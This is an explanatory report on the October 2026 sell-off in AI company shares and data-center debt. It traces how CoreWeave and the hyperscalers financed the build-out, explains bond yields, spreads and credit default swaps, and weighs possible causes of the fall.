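# The October 2026 sell-off in AI stocks and data-center debt

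## What is being built with borrowed money, and how do markets price the risk?

In mid-October 2026 investors sold the shares of artificial intelligence (AI) companies and the debt of companies that run data centers, and the prices of both fell sharply. Data centers are large buildings full of specialized chips, on which AI developers train their models and run them for customers. Companies have been building them very fast, and since 2025 they have paid for more and more of them with borrowed money. Whether lenders are repaid depends largely on how much people and businesses spend on AI over the coming years, and in October many investors began to doubt that they would spend enough.

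The biggest builders are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies: chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (which owns Google) and Meta. At the end of October 2026 these four planned $720–740 billion of capital expenditure for the year, by the tally of Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. The total is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*. (The $828 billion in the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, takes the top of the same range and adds Elon Musk's SpaceX.)

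Neoclouds are younger companies, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, that rent out AI computing capacity. They spend far less than the hyperscalers but have no large older business to fund that spending, so they borrow.

### One dollar through the build-out

An AI developer such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, can get more computing power by signing a contract with CoreWeave for a fixed amount of capacity over several years. Such contracts are generally take-or-pay, meaning that the customer owes the fee whether or not it uses the machines. At the end of 2025 they ran for about five years on average, according to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, and customers had committed to $60.7 billion that CoreWeave had yet to earn, compared with 2025 revenue of $5.1 billion. Contracted but unearned revenue is called backlog, though companies differ a little in how they count it.

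CoreWeave borrows against its customer contracts to buy chips. In July 2025, CoreWeave (2025) announced a $2.6 billion loan from a group of banks, led by Morgan Stanley and the Japanese bank MUFG, to buy and maintain equipment for a long-term agreement with OpenAI. The loan is secured by nearly everything owned by one subsidiary, CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VII. This subsidiary is a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to own an asset and borrow against it. The loan is due in August 2030, so CoreWeave has about five years to repay it from the contract's fees.

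Most of the money borrowed for a new data center goes to the makers of chips and other equipment before the customer has paid much in fees. As a rule of thumb, the building accounts for about a quarter of the cost, and the servers, chips and networking inside account for the rest, according to *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), by three economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. Nitin Agrawal, CoreWeave's chief financial officer, told analysts on the company's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that a typical five-year contract is profitable over its term, but that the costs, mainly capital expenditure, come at the start.

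CoreWeave spent $7.7 billion on property and equipment in the first three months of 2026, while its operations brought in $3.0 billion of cash, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). Its free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, was therefore about minus $4.7 billion. The company covered the shortfall with about $2.0 billion of new debt (after repayments), $2.0 billion from a private sale of shares and $0.8 billion from its cash balance. It had also added $4.6 billion of equipment that it had not yet paid for, part of it on credit arranged through the manufacturers.

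The chain often includes another borrower. CoreWeave rents many of its buildings from data-center developers such as Applied Digital, a Dallas company that borrows to build them and repays its lenders, including bondholders, out of the rent. CoreWeave pays that rent out of the fees it collects from the AI developer, so they all depend on the AI developer's ability to pay. That money has to come from the AI developer's own customers or from investors willing to cover its losses.

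BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) describes a version of the same arrangement that hyperscalers use. Several sponsors put some money into a special-purpose vehicle, which borrows the rest and builds the data center. The hyperscaler usually takes a minority stake and signs a long lease, and it may add guarantees. Its lease payments service the debt. In economic terms the hyperscaler has borrowed to build a data center, but most of the debt stays off its balance sheet.

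### From cash to debt

Until recently the hyperscalers had little need to borrow. Their older businesses, such as advertising, software and online shopping, earned enough to pay for what they built, and they carried less debt than other American companies. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) dates the change to 2025, when AI companies' investment needs outgrew the cash their businesses generated. Borrowing then sped up in the first half of 2026. By the third quarter, all of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's count except Microsoft had negative free cash flow.

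Bonds filled much of the gap. BIS figures show that hyperscalers sold over $100 billion of bonds in 2025. Both the BIS and the Bank of England count Oracle as a hyperscaler. In November 2026, the Bank of England estimated that hyperscalers' AI-related bond sales would more than double to over $305 billion for the year, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

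Alphabet alone raised just under $85 billion by selling new shares in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bank of England. Aldasoro and colleagues now look too pessimistic for thinking, in January 2026, that share sales would be slow and expensive because AI companies' share prices were volatile and new shares dilute existing owners. But spending plans have grown as well. Within about half a year, analysts' average forecast of hyperscaler capital expenditure for 2028 rose from under $600 billion to over $1 trillion. The Bank expected the need for debt to keep growing alongside the share sales.

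Some of the money comes from private credit, which is lending by investment funds and insurers instead of banks or the public bond market. A fund negotiates directly with the borrower and usually keeps the loan until it falls due, so it can fit the terms to a half-built data center in a way a standard bond cannot. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that outstanding private credit to AI-related companies is more than $200 billion, up from almost nothing about a decade earlier.

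They also gave a more principled reason for borrowing, which is that debt spreads the cost of an asset over the years in which the asset earns money. This argument is good for buildings but weaker for chips, which are most of the cost. The Bank of England warned that chips have short and uncertain lives, and that investors in long-term debt generally want to lend for longer than that. So far most AI debt has run for more than ten years and has paid for buildings and facilities, but even a building loses value if it cannot power and cool the next generation of chips. How quickly chips lose their economic value is disputed. Shortages have kept older ones in demand, but rapid improvement could make them obsolete early.

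### Bond prices and the cost of the next loan

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The borrower promises a fixed payment every year, called the coupon, and repayment of the face value on a set date, called the maturity. These promises stay the same when the bond is sold, but its price can change. The yield is the annual return an investor earns by buying the bond at today's price and holding it to maturity, so it changes when the price does.

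Suppose a company sells a five-year bond with a face value of $100 that pays $7 a year. An investor who buys it for $100 earns 7% a year. Soon afterwards, bad news lowers the bond's price to $80. The next buyer still collects $7 a year, which is 8.75% of the $80 purchase price, and also gains $20 when the bond repays $100 at maturity. Including that gain, the yield is about 12.6% a year, nearly double the original 7%.

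The company has lost nothing on the old bond, on which it still owes $7 a year. But if it wants to borrow again, nobody has a reason to lend to it at 7% when its existing bond offers 12.6%. Another $1 billion would now cost it about $126 million a year in interest rather than $70 million. And if it cannot repay the first bond out of its earnings when that bond matures, it has to replace it at the market rate at that time. Avoiding borrowing during a bad year in the bond market is much harder for a company that spends more than twice its operating cash flow, as CoreWeave did in early 2026, than for one that has finished building. In October, when CoreWeave's yields had passed 15%, John Atkins of the data firm PitchBook told Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, that investors had soured on risky borrowers because those companies would one day have to replace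 their debt at "punishingly high rates."

The yield on a company's bond depends partly on government bond yields. Investors treat the bonds of governments such as that of the United States as close to free of default risk, and the extra yield a company pays over government bonds of similar maturity is its spread. If the government pays 5% and the company 8%, the spread is three percentage points, or 300 basis points. A company's borrowing costs can therefore rise with government yields even if investors' view of the company hasn't changed. This happened in 2026, when government yields reached near two-decade highs in several advanced economies, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of November.

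A loan's spread roughly indicates how risky lenders think it is. Aldasoro and colleagues compared private credit loans and found an average spread of 6.2 percentage points for AI-related borrowers and 6.1 for everyone else. Lenders apparently saw AI companies as average risks, while shareholders were paying prices that implied extraordinary profits. The three economists suggested that either the lenders had underestimated the risk or the shareholders had overestimated the profits. It seems possible that neither had. A company with some chance of enormous profits and some chance of failure could deserve both a high share price and an ordinary spread, because a lender gets back only the loan and the interest, however well the company does. Still, the comparison suggests that at the start of 2026 lenders were not charging extra for the possibility that the whole AI boom would disappoint.

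Many lenders also rely on credit ratings, which agencies such as Moody's, S&P and Fitch assign to show how likely a debt is to be repaid. Ratings from AAA, the highest, down to BBB− (Baa3 in Moody's notation) count as investment grade. Bonds rated lower are called junk or high-yield bonds, and CCC is close to the bottom. The cutoff matters because many insurers and pension funds can hold little or no junk.

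Rating agencies rate individual debts as well as companies, and two CoreWeave loans show how much ratings can differ within one company. In March 2026 CoreWeave arranged a loan of up to $8.5 billion, secured on computing equipment and a contract with one "leading AI enterprise". Moody's rated it A3, comfortably investment grade, and the floating-rate part cost 2.25 percentage points over SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight loans between financial firms. In May CoreWeave (2026) closed another loan, for $3.1 billion, to serve two large customers without investment-grade ratings. Moody's rated this one Ba2, which is junk, and it cost 4.5 points over SOFR. Both loans went to CoreWeave subsidiaries to pay for the same kind of equipment, so most of the difference probably comes from the creditworthiness of the customers who had promised to pay the fees.

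Investors can also insure against default. In a credit default swap (CDS), the buyer pays an annual fee, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. Traders quote the fee in basis points of the debt insured, so at 1,000 basis points, protecting $10 million of bonds costs $1 million a year. That level is a common marker of distressed debt, meaning debt priced as if default were a serious possibility. But CDS prices are an imperfect forecast of default. When they rose for hyperscalers, the BIS attributed the increase partly to doubts about whether the projects would be profitable and partly to the volume of new debt.

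### How easy credit was in the summer of 2026

Lenders were keen to finance data centers four months before the sell-off. In June 2026 a subsidiary of Applied Digital (2026) sold $1.59 billion of junk bonds to finance a building at Polaris Forge 1, its data-center campus in Ellendale, North Dakota, with CoreWeave as the tenant. The bonds carried a 7% coupon and sold at face value, so they yielded 7%. In November 2025 another subsidiary had sold $2.35 billion of bonds for the same campus with a 9.25% coupon at 97% of face value, according to Latham & Watkins (2025), the law firm that advised the banks on the sale. The discount raised the yield to about 10%. On $1.59 billion, a yield three percentage points lower saves the borrower about $48 million a year.

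The two yields were not quite prices for the same project, although Stan (2026) treated them that way in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*. The November money went to two other buildings on the campus, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Lowenstein Represents Applied Digital in Pricing $2.35 Billion of Senior Secured Notes* shows. The tenant's credit may also have been about to improve. According to a separate announcement by Applied Digital (2026), the company agreed four days before the June sale to transfer CoreWeave's lease on "Building 3" to a CoreWeave subsidiary if that subsidiary obtained an investment-grade rating. Bond buyers who expected a safer tenant had a reason to accept less interest. Even so, a fall of three percentage points in seven months is large, and it fits a wider market in which AI companies were borrowing heavily. The Bank of England reported that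 AI companies accounted for 41% of new US junk bonds in the first part of 2026, excluding those that replaced old debt. At the end of 2025, they had made up 1% of the JP Morgan index of such bonds.

CoreWeave's lenders were relaxing their terms too. Offers for the May loan exceeded the amount on sale, and the company got the rate cut by half a percentage point while the banks were still marketing it. In August CoreWeave (2026) announced another $2.6 billion loan, which had a maturity of about five years even though the customer contracts behind it averaged three. The company presented this mismatch as a sign that lenders were confident in long-term demand for chips. But CoreWeave would also have to repay whatever it still owed when those contracts ended with revenue from renewals or new customers.

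## What fell in mid-October 2026, and by how much?

The selling began in Seoul on Tuesday, October 6, but did not hit Wall Street hard until Wednesday, October 14. In the week that ended on Friday, October 16, CoreWeave's shares lost a quarter of their value and South Korea's main share index lost about a seventh. The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, lost about 2% that week, after closing at a record high on October 6.

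### Day by day, October 6 to 16

South Korea's main index, the KOSPI, fell on October 6 and on each of the next six trading days, according to *Black Thursday* (Lee, 2026). Lee puts the total loss at about 20%, with only about 5% lost by the end of the first week. In New York, the PHLX Semiconductor Index (SOX), which tracks large chip companies, began its own losing streak on October 7.

Shares of companies that had borrowed heavily for data centers fell on Thursday, October 8. By early afternoon CoreWeave was down 7%, Nebius 6% and Oracle 5%, while most cloud software companies barely moved. Moadel (2026), in *CoreWeave Sinks 7% as Financed AI Buildout Names Sell Off*, attributed the difference to how the neoclouds had paid for their expansion. On Friday the S&P 500 rose 0.6%, its first gain since Tuesday's record (Altoona Mirror, *Street finishes record week with gains, others indecisive*,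 2026). Nine of the index's 11 sectors rose, although chip shares were weak (TheStreet Pro, *A Broad Friday Rally Takes the S&P 500 Just Below Record Highs*).

Chip shares fell again on Monday the 12th and Tuesday the 13th, as did the KOSPI, whose two largest stocks, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, are the world's biggest makers of memory chips. Closing levels in Lee's article and in *韩股本周累跌14.46%，创2008年10月以来最大周跌幅* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, imply that the index lost about 9% in the three sessions from the 12th to the 14th. Seoul is 13 hours ahead of New York, so these losses came before CoreWeave's worst day. Investors also began to sell CoreWeave's bonds on Tuesday.

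CoreWeave's shares broke on Wednesday the 14th. They fell 15.5%, their worst day since February, and a second day of bond selling pushed the yields on the company's bonds above 15%, Phillips and Peck reported. Lee gives the falls of three other companies that day:

- Dell Technologies, which makes AI servers, lost 11.3%.
- Nebius lost 10.1%.
- Oracle lost 8.8%.

Smaller companies fell just as much. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Every bottom-five stock fell double digits on October 14* (2026) ranked 383 stocks by their moves that day. DigitalOcean, which rents cloud computing to smaller businesses, fell 14.7%, and Cipher Digital and Iren, two bitcoin miners that had moved into AI data centers, each fell about 12%. Four of the five biggest gainers were drug and health companies, led by Bristol Myers Squibb, which rose 4.6%. The S&P 500 fell a little over 1%.

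Asian markets had closed before any of this happened, so they reacted on Thursday. The KOSPI opened 5.6% lower. It fell more than 8% during the session, triggering an automatic trading halt, and closed down 7.6%. Samsung lost 9.5% and SK Hynix 11.1%. Nearly 400 trillion won (about $300 billion) of market value disappeared in one day. Japan's Nikkei 225 lost 4.9%, Taiwan's main index 3.4% and Hong Kong's Hang Seng 1.0%, according to EconoTimes' *KOSPI Ends Oct. 15 at 5,554.22 After Intraday Trading Halt* (2026).

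In New York on Thursday, the S&P 500 changed little, though the SOX fell for a seventh session. Insurance on CoreWeave's debt kept getting more expensive. EconoTimes' *Nasdaq Drops 4.5% for Week as AI Infrastructure Debt Draws Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the price of a five-year credit default swap neared 1,100 basis points. Debt is considered distressed above 1,000.

On Friday the 16th Asian and European markets rose, and the KOSPI recovered 2%. American shares also opened slightly higher but sank through the afternoon, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 84 Points as Tech Stocks Lead the Selloff* (2026). CoreWeave fell another 12%. The chipmakers Intel and Micron lost 5.8% and 5.6%, and the SOX fell 3.8%. This was the index's eighth fall in a row, its longest such run since 2008, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq Drops 4.48% as Dow Rises 0.68%* (2026).

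The market steadied on Monday the 19th, when the Nasdaq Composite, an index of nearly all the shares listed on the Nasdaq exchange, gained 1.1%. CoreWeave's shares rose more than 7% during the day but closed 0.4% lower, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 0.4% as Nasdaq Climbs After AI Selloff* (2026).

### The falls side by side

In the table, a fall over a range of dates runs from the close on the first date to the close on the last. The KOSPI's weekly fall starts from Thursday, October 8, because the Seoul exchange was closed for a public holiday on the 9th.

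| Market | Fall in one day | Fall over a longer period |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 | 2.5% (October 16) | 5.5% (October 9–16) |
| Nasdaq Composite | 2.1% (October 16) | 4.5% (October 9–16) |
| S&P 500 | 1.1% (October 16) | 1.9% (October 9–16) |
| SOX chip index | 3.8% (October 16) | At least 11% (September 30–October 16) |
| KOSPI (South Korea) | 7.6% (October 15) | 14.5% (October 8–16) |
| Nikkei 225 (Japan) | 4.9% (October 15) | – |
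| Taiwan's main index | 3.4% (October 15) | – |
| CoreWeave shares | 15.5% (October 14) | 25.2% (October 9–16) |
| CoreWeave bonds | Yield above 15% (October 14) | – |
| CoreWeave five-year CDS | Price near 1,100 basis points (October 15) | – |

The SOX fell at least 11% in October through Friday the 16th. Phillips and Peck reported that it was down 7.5% for the month by the close on October 14, and it fell another 3.8% on Friday. The 11% doesn't include Thursday's fall.

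Two days accounted for all of CoreWeave's loss that week. The shares fell 15.5% and then 12%, a combined loss of about 26%. That is slightly more than they lost over the whole week, so their moves on the other three days roughly canceled out.

The KOSPI fell 14.5%, its worst week since October 2008. That figure includes Friday's recovery; on Thursday the index was about 16% below its level a week earlier. By then the seven-session slide had erased more than 1,100 trillion won of market value, or roughly $800 billion. On October 15 the KOSPI stood about 40% below its June 19 peak. The October figures imply that it had already lost about a quarter of its value before the slide began, so October's selling accounts for less than half of the fall from the peak.

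### What the Nasdaq 100's 5.5% measures

The Nasdaq 100 consists of the 100 largest nonfinancial companies on the Nasdaq exchange and leans even more heavily on big technology companies than the Nasdaq Composite does. EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Falls 5.5%; Earlier Marks Memos Outline AI Debt Risks* (2026) reports a 5.5% drop for the week through October 16, which means from the close on Friday the 9th to the close on Friday the 16th. The headline doesn't give the period, so a reader could easily mistake the drop for a one-day crash. Holloway (2026), in *The Weekly Close*, gives 5.64% for the same week, a difference too small to matter here.

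The daily figures are consistent with the reported decline covering the whole week. The index lost about 2.1% on the 14th and 2.5% on the 16th, or about 4.5% combined, which leaves roughly one percentage point for the other three days.

On October 30, EconoTimes' *Nasdaq 100 Logs October Slide as Chip and AI Stocks Weaken* (2026) reported a larger fall, with the index 10% below its October high, the usual threshold for a correction. That figure is measured from the peak and includes two more weeks of trading, so we can't tell much from it about how bad the week of October 12 was.

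Some reports of Friday's trading also used prices from before the close. *Wall Street tumbles as worries about AI trade and high oil prices* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reported the SOX down 2.5% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, down 0.55%. They finished down 3.8% and 0.3%. The timing probably also explains why Reuters had the S&P 500 on course for its steepest weekly loss since January, while the Associated Press, in ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 10/16/2026* (2026), called it the worst week since June. The index was down 2.1% for the week at the level Reuters quoted and finished down 1.9%.

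### How much of the market fell?

Most of the American stock market suffered little damage that week. The Dow gained 0.7% while the Nasdaq Composite lost 4.5%, the widest weekly gap between them since July 2002. Sterling (2026) reports in *The AI Builders Sank. Oil, Pills and Groceries Rallied* that companies selling chips, servers, storage and data centers had one of their worst weeks of the year, while oil producers, drugmakers and grocery suppliers had one of their best. In a general panic, all of these stocks would normally fall together.

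Friday's trading was similarly divided. Six of the S&P 500's 11 sectors were down shortly before the close. In that index, 19 companies reached new highs and one reached a new low, while on the Nasdaq exchange 49 stocks reached new highs and 263 reached new lows.

The losses also followed a long rise. The Nasdaq Composite was having its first losing week in five, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks tumble as AI debt fears rattle Wall Street* (2026). Even after the fall, it was up 12.5% for the year, and the S&P 500 was up 11.9%.

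Still, some of the gains elsewhere were not signs of confidence. Oil prices jumped more than 3% on Friday because of worries about supply from the Middle East. Higher oil prices help oil producers but hurt most other companies. Nervous investors often move into shares of companies that sell medicine and groceries, because people keep buying both in bad times. "There is some fear in the market," Rob Haworth, an investment strategist at US Bank Wealth Management, told Reuters.

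The Russell 2000, an index of small American companies, lost 3% over the week, more than the S&P 500. By October 9, small companies' shares had already fallen for five straight weeks, their longest such run since 2022, according to TheStreet Pro. Their decline began before the sell-off in AI shares, so AI doesn't explain all of it.

The S&P 500 also depends on AI companies more than a 2% fall suggests. Most of its gain in 2026 had come from AI-related technology shares, according to Reuters. The median company in the index was up only about 6% for the year, and about 185 of the 500 were down. In the week to October 16, gains in other industries offset part of the losses in AI shares, but those industries had contributed much less to the year's rise, and a longer fall would have been harder to offset.

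## What set off the selling?

No single piece of news explains the sell-off. The best candidate is a U.S. inflation report released on the morning of Wednesday, October 14, the day CoreWeave's shares fell most. But investors had begun selling the company's bonds the day before, and Korean shares had been falling for more than a week. Phillips and Peck, who covered Wednesday's selling for the news site Axios, called its immediate cause "tough to pinpoint."

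### Inflation, oil and the Federal Reserve

In September 2026 the US Federal Reserve raised its benchmark interest rate for the first time since 2023. Investors thought it might raise rates again before the end of the year, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026). Much of the new inflation came from energy. The American and Israeli war with Iran was pushing up fuel prices, and diesel had reached a record price, according to *Inflation heats up in September*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

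These worries were already affecting share prices before the inflation report. When the KOSPI fell 2.6% on October 8, Yonhap's *Seoul shares down for 3rd day amid inflation worries* (2026) attributed the fall to oil prices and the Fed's signals that it might have to raise rates again. Samsung and SK Hynix each lost about 2.4% that day, slightly less than the index. A week later they fell much further than the index, which suggests that investors by then had a reason to sell chip shares in particular.

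The report on October 14 showed that consumer prices rose 0.6% in September, after 0.4% in August, and were 3.7% higher than a year earlier. Gasoline rose 9.1% and accounted for more than half of the monthly increase. The overall increase was almost exactly the 0.57% that forecasters had predicted, according to the blogger Inflation Guy (2026) in *Inflation Guy’s CPI Summary (September 2026)*. But core prices, which exclude food and energy, rose 0.3%, more than the 0.22% forecasters had expected.

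That is a small miss, but Brown (2026), in *New inflation warning sign*, took the report as evidence that price pressures were spreading beyond energy. Traders raised the probability of another Fed increase in October from about 22% to 52%. The yield on 10-year US government bonds, known as Treasuries, briefly rose above 5.30%. (Inflation then slowed a little: the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) shows a rise of 0.4% for October.)

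### How higher rates hurt AI companies

Higher rates make old debt more expensive to replace. In April, CoreWeave sold $2.75 billion of bonds with a 9.75% coupon. On October 14, they traded at 81 cents on the dollar and yielded more than 15%. David Royal, the chief financial and investment officer of Thrivent, told MarketWatch that many AI borrowers had taken on fairly short-term debt, "but you can't refinance it at 15%."

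Higher rates also reduce what distant profits are worth today. A dollar that arrives in ten years is worth less than a dollar now, because an investor can earn a return on today's dollar in the meantime. If investors require a return of *r* a year, a profit of *P* in *n* years has a present value of *P* / (1 + *r*)^*n*.

Suppose a company will earn $100 in ten years and investors require a return of 8% a year. That profit is worth $100 / 1.08^10 today, or $46.32. If investors start to require 9%, its value falls 8.8%, to $42.24. The value of a $100 profit that arrives next year falls only 0.9%, from $92.59 to $91.74. So higher rates hurt a company that expects most of its profits in the 2030s much more than a grocery chain that is already profitable.

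The same formula can test whether the rise in yields on October 14 was large enough to matter. If the required return rises from 8% to 8.2%, a profit ten years away loses about 1.8% of its value. Debt magnifies the loss for shareholders, who own only what is left after lenders are repaid. If a business is worth $100 and owes $70, a fall of $1.80 takes 6% off the shareholders' $30. CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5%, and most of that morning's rise in yields had disappeared by the afternoon.

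### Treasury yields fell during the sell-off

The US Treasury records yields at about 3:30 p.m. New York time each day, so its figures don't include the brief rise on the morning of the 14th. The yields below come from EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Treasury Yield Fell 22 Basis Points to 5.09%* (2026) and *U.S. 10-Year Treasury Par Yield Falls Nine Basis Points to 5.10%* (2026).

| Date | 10-year Treasury yield | Share prices |
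|---|---|---|
| October 5 | 5.31% | S&P 500 closes at a record the next day |
| October 14 | 5.19% | CoreWeave falls 15.5% |
| October 15 | 5.10% | KOSPI falls 7.6% |
| October 16 | 5.09% | CoreWeave falls 12%, SOX chip index 3.8% |

The timing suggests that rising Treasury yields were not the main cause. The S&P 500 set a record around October 5, when yields were at their highest in the table. AI shares fell hardest as yields were coming down, and they stayed down afterward. Phillips and Peck thought the AI sell-off caused the reversal in yields on the 14th, because nervous investors seemed to be moving into government bonds.

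This doesn't rule out interest rates as a contributing cause. A yield of 5.1% is still high, and it hurts a company that has to borrow every few months, even in a week when yields fall slightly. High rates may well have made AI companies fragile, but they are a poor explanation for why investors sold that week, or why they sold CoreWeave and bought drugmakers.

### Doubts about particular borrowers

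The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt had been rising for months. A five-year credit default swap cost about 547 basis points at the end of June and almost 881 on Monday, October 12, according to MarketWatch. By Thursday it was near 1,100. About 60% of the increase came before the inflation report. The price of a CDS also depends much less directly on Treasury yields than a bond's price does.

Lenders were also losing confidence in other weak borrowers. The average spread on CCC-rated bonds (their extra yield over Treasuries) rose from 9.04 percentage points in early May to 12.67 on October 13, the day before the report. The average for all junk bonds was only 3.16 points. Investors were demanding more compensation for the risk of default, mainly from the riskiest companies.

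Craig Manchuck, a bond manager at Osterweis Capital Management, told MarketWatch that investors feared CoreWeave had borrowed too much too fast and might run out of ways to raise more money. CoreWeave replied that it was confident in its funding and that its backlog more than covered its debts.

Doubts about borrowers fit the order of events better than interest rates do. The doubts were growing before October 14, and they explain why neoclouds fell on October 8 while most cloud software companies barely moved. But they had been building since June, so they don't by themselves explain why the crash came in October rather than in August or December.

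### Firmus and the delayed share offerings

Companies that cannot borrow cheaply can sell shares instead, but that also became harder in early October. Firmus, an Australian data-center operator backed by the chipmaker Nvidia, had planned to raise about $5 billion in an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. The offering would have been Australia's second-largest. Firmus abandoned the plan on Friday, October 9, Sydney time, citing market conditions, and said it would look for private money (Murdoch and Chen, 2026, *Australian Nvidia-backed AI data centre operator Firmus scraps $5 billion IPO*).

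The offering priced Firmus ambitiously, at $30.6 billion, nearly three times its valuation at the start of August. Firmus expected revenue of $51 million in its 2026 financial year, according to 东方财富网's *澳洲最大IPO遭遇重大挫折！英伟达支持的Firmus推迟上市计划* (2026), so the valuation was about 600 times annual revenue. The company had completed 46 megawatts of data-center capacity and had another 912 megawatts in development. John Pearce, the chief investment officer of the Australian pension fund UniSuper, thought the valuation was unreasonable and worried that Firmus would have to keep selling debt and shares to pay for its expansion.

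Some of these objections apply only to Firmus, but heavy spending, reliance on a few large customers and profits that are years away are concerns for neoclouds in general. Phillips and Peck counted Firmus's IPO among a string of delayed ones, and took the delays as a sign that investors were uncomfortable with the prices of some AI companies.

Doubts about Firmus's offering may have contributed to the selling in New York on Thursday, October 8, but more likely, buyers turned away from Firmus for the same reasons that other investors were selling CoreWeave. CoreWeave and Nebius were already down by early afternoon that day, when it was about 4 a.m. on Friday in Sydney and Firmus had probably not yet announced that the offering had failed. On Thursday in Sydney, however, investors' doubts about the offering had sent shares in Maas Group, a Firmus shareholder and contractor, down by as much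 as 30%. American investors could have known about that before their own market opened. The offering doesn't explain the much larger falls six days later.

### The Goldman Sachs warning

Goldman Sachs also warned about AI debt in mid-October, though its warning did not necessarily move prices. Louis Miller, a strategist at the bank, gave the warning in a weekly note, which 许 summarized in *高盛抛出“惊悚图表”* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Miller wrote that spreads on hyperscalers' debt were at their widest of the year, while their share prices had only begun to fall. When spreads were last close to that level, in July, the shares were about 15% cheaper. Miller concluded that either bond investors were too pessimistic or the shares had about 15% further to fall.

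A comparison with one earlier month is weak evidence for a forecast of that size, because the companies' expected profits may have changed after July. The note's argument about spending is stronger. According to Goldman's figures, hyperscalers' capital spending was 116% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and analysts expected growth to slow to about 20% by the end of 2027.

That slowdown matters for profits because of how companies account for chips. When a hyperscaler buys chips, the chipmaker books the sale at once, but the hyperscaler spreads the cost over several years as depreciation. Rapid growth in spending therefore raises their combined profits at first and reduces them later. Goldman estimated that this spending would add about 11 percentage points to S&P 500 earnings-per-share growth in 2026 and 7 points in 2027, then subtract 1 point in 2028. Miller thought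 investors had shifted their attention from how much analysts would raise profit forecasts to whether companies could keep financing the build-out and earn a return on it.

The note came too late to have caused the week's losses. It cites the volume of options trading on Friday, when investors bought more protection against falling shares than on almost any other day of the year. It also gives a five-day loss of 24.8% for neoclouds, very close to what CoreWeave's shares lost between October 9 and 16. Miller saw investors moving money from AI into other shares, and recommended owning the S&P 500 without its AI companies rather than selling everything. On Monday the 19th, the next trading day, the Nasdaq Composite rose.

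Jeffrey Papai, a bond trader at Goldman, had given a similar warning in July. He wrote that $75 billion of AI-related bonds in a month had left the market struggling, and that as little as $25 billion might now be enough to cause trouble, according to 赵 in another Wallstreetcn article, *AI债务泡沫要破了*. Bond prices fell, but the S&P 500 barely moved, and it reached a record in early October even though shareholders had been able to read about the debt problem for three months.

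### Crowded positions

When many funds own the same shares, a modest fall in the price can grow even if nobody learns anything new about the companies. Some funds reach their limits on losses and have to sell, which lowers the price further and pushes other funds to their limits.

Miller's note contains some evidence that AI shares were crowded. Hedge funds' exposure to the market, adjusted for how sharply their shares tend to move, was higher than it had been 67% of the time in the past five years. Their net leverage, the size of their bets relative to their own money, was higher than it had been only 17% of the time. So the funds had chosen unusually volatile shares without making especially large bets overall. They could lose money quickly when those shares fell, but their low leverage makes a wave of forced sales by heavily indebted funds less likely.

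The losses also spread to companies that don't borrow to build data centers as neoclouds do. Over the same five days, shares of optical networking equipment makers fell 21.4% and those of memory-chip makers fell 16.6%. Funds selling everything they had bought as a bet on AI would explain these declines, but investors could also have expected data-center spending to slow, which would hurt both groups. Memory makers also had Chinese competition to worry about. Without records of who sold and why, it is hard to separate the two explanations.

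Crowding is also a poor guide to when selling will begin. Relative to the S&P 500 without AI companies, Goldman's broad basket of AI shares had fallen about 25% since its June high, so some investors had been selling for months.

### Why that week?

The inflation report probably contributed to the falls on October 14. American shares opened lower after it, and analysts told Phillips and Peck that sudden moves in government bond yields often lead investors to sell corporate bonds too. When the report came out, CoreWeave's bonds were already falling and a large AI share offering had just failed.

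After that, prices may have kept falling without much outside news. More expensive borrowing makes CoreWeave a riskier company, which gives investors a reason to sell more of its bonds and shares. This could explain why the selling went on after Treasury yields came back down, but not why bond investors started selling on Tuesday the 13th, a day before the report. It is also unclear why CoreWeave's shares fell sharply again on Friday the 16th, when Treasury yields hardly changed and the jump in oil prices did little harm to the Dow.

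## Why did CoreWeave's debt fall to distressed prices?

The bonds that fell in October are debts of the parent company, CoreWeave, Inc. Its subsidiaries hold many of its large contracts and borrow from their own lenders, who have first claim on what the customers pay, so the parent's bondholders depend on what is left over. By October 2026 the parent owed so much that it would probably have to borrow again to repay some of it, and every fall in the bonds' price made new borrowing more expensive.

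### What CoreWeave owed and earned

CoreWeave had $35.6 billion of debt on June 30, the last reporting date before the sell-off. Larger totals include its leases. Edwards (2026), in *CoreWeave investor explains how the loss-making AI ‘neocloud’ provider will claw its…*, added $16.3 billion of operating leases to reach $52 billion. The balance sheet in CoreWeave's second-quarter results (CoreWeave, 2026) shows $51.6 billion, made up of $35.1 billion of debt, probably after subtracting discounts and fees, and $16.5 billion of leases of all kinds.

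CoreWeave is committed to paying rent on its leases, but the rent is due gradually, so the company never has to refinance a large lease sum on one date. The $35.6 billion figure is therefore better for judging whether CoreWeave can refinance, though the $52 billion figure better shows how much it has promised to pay in total.

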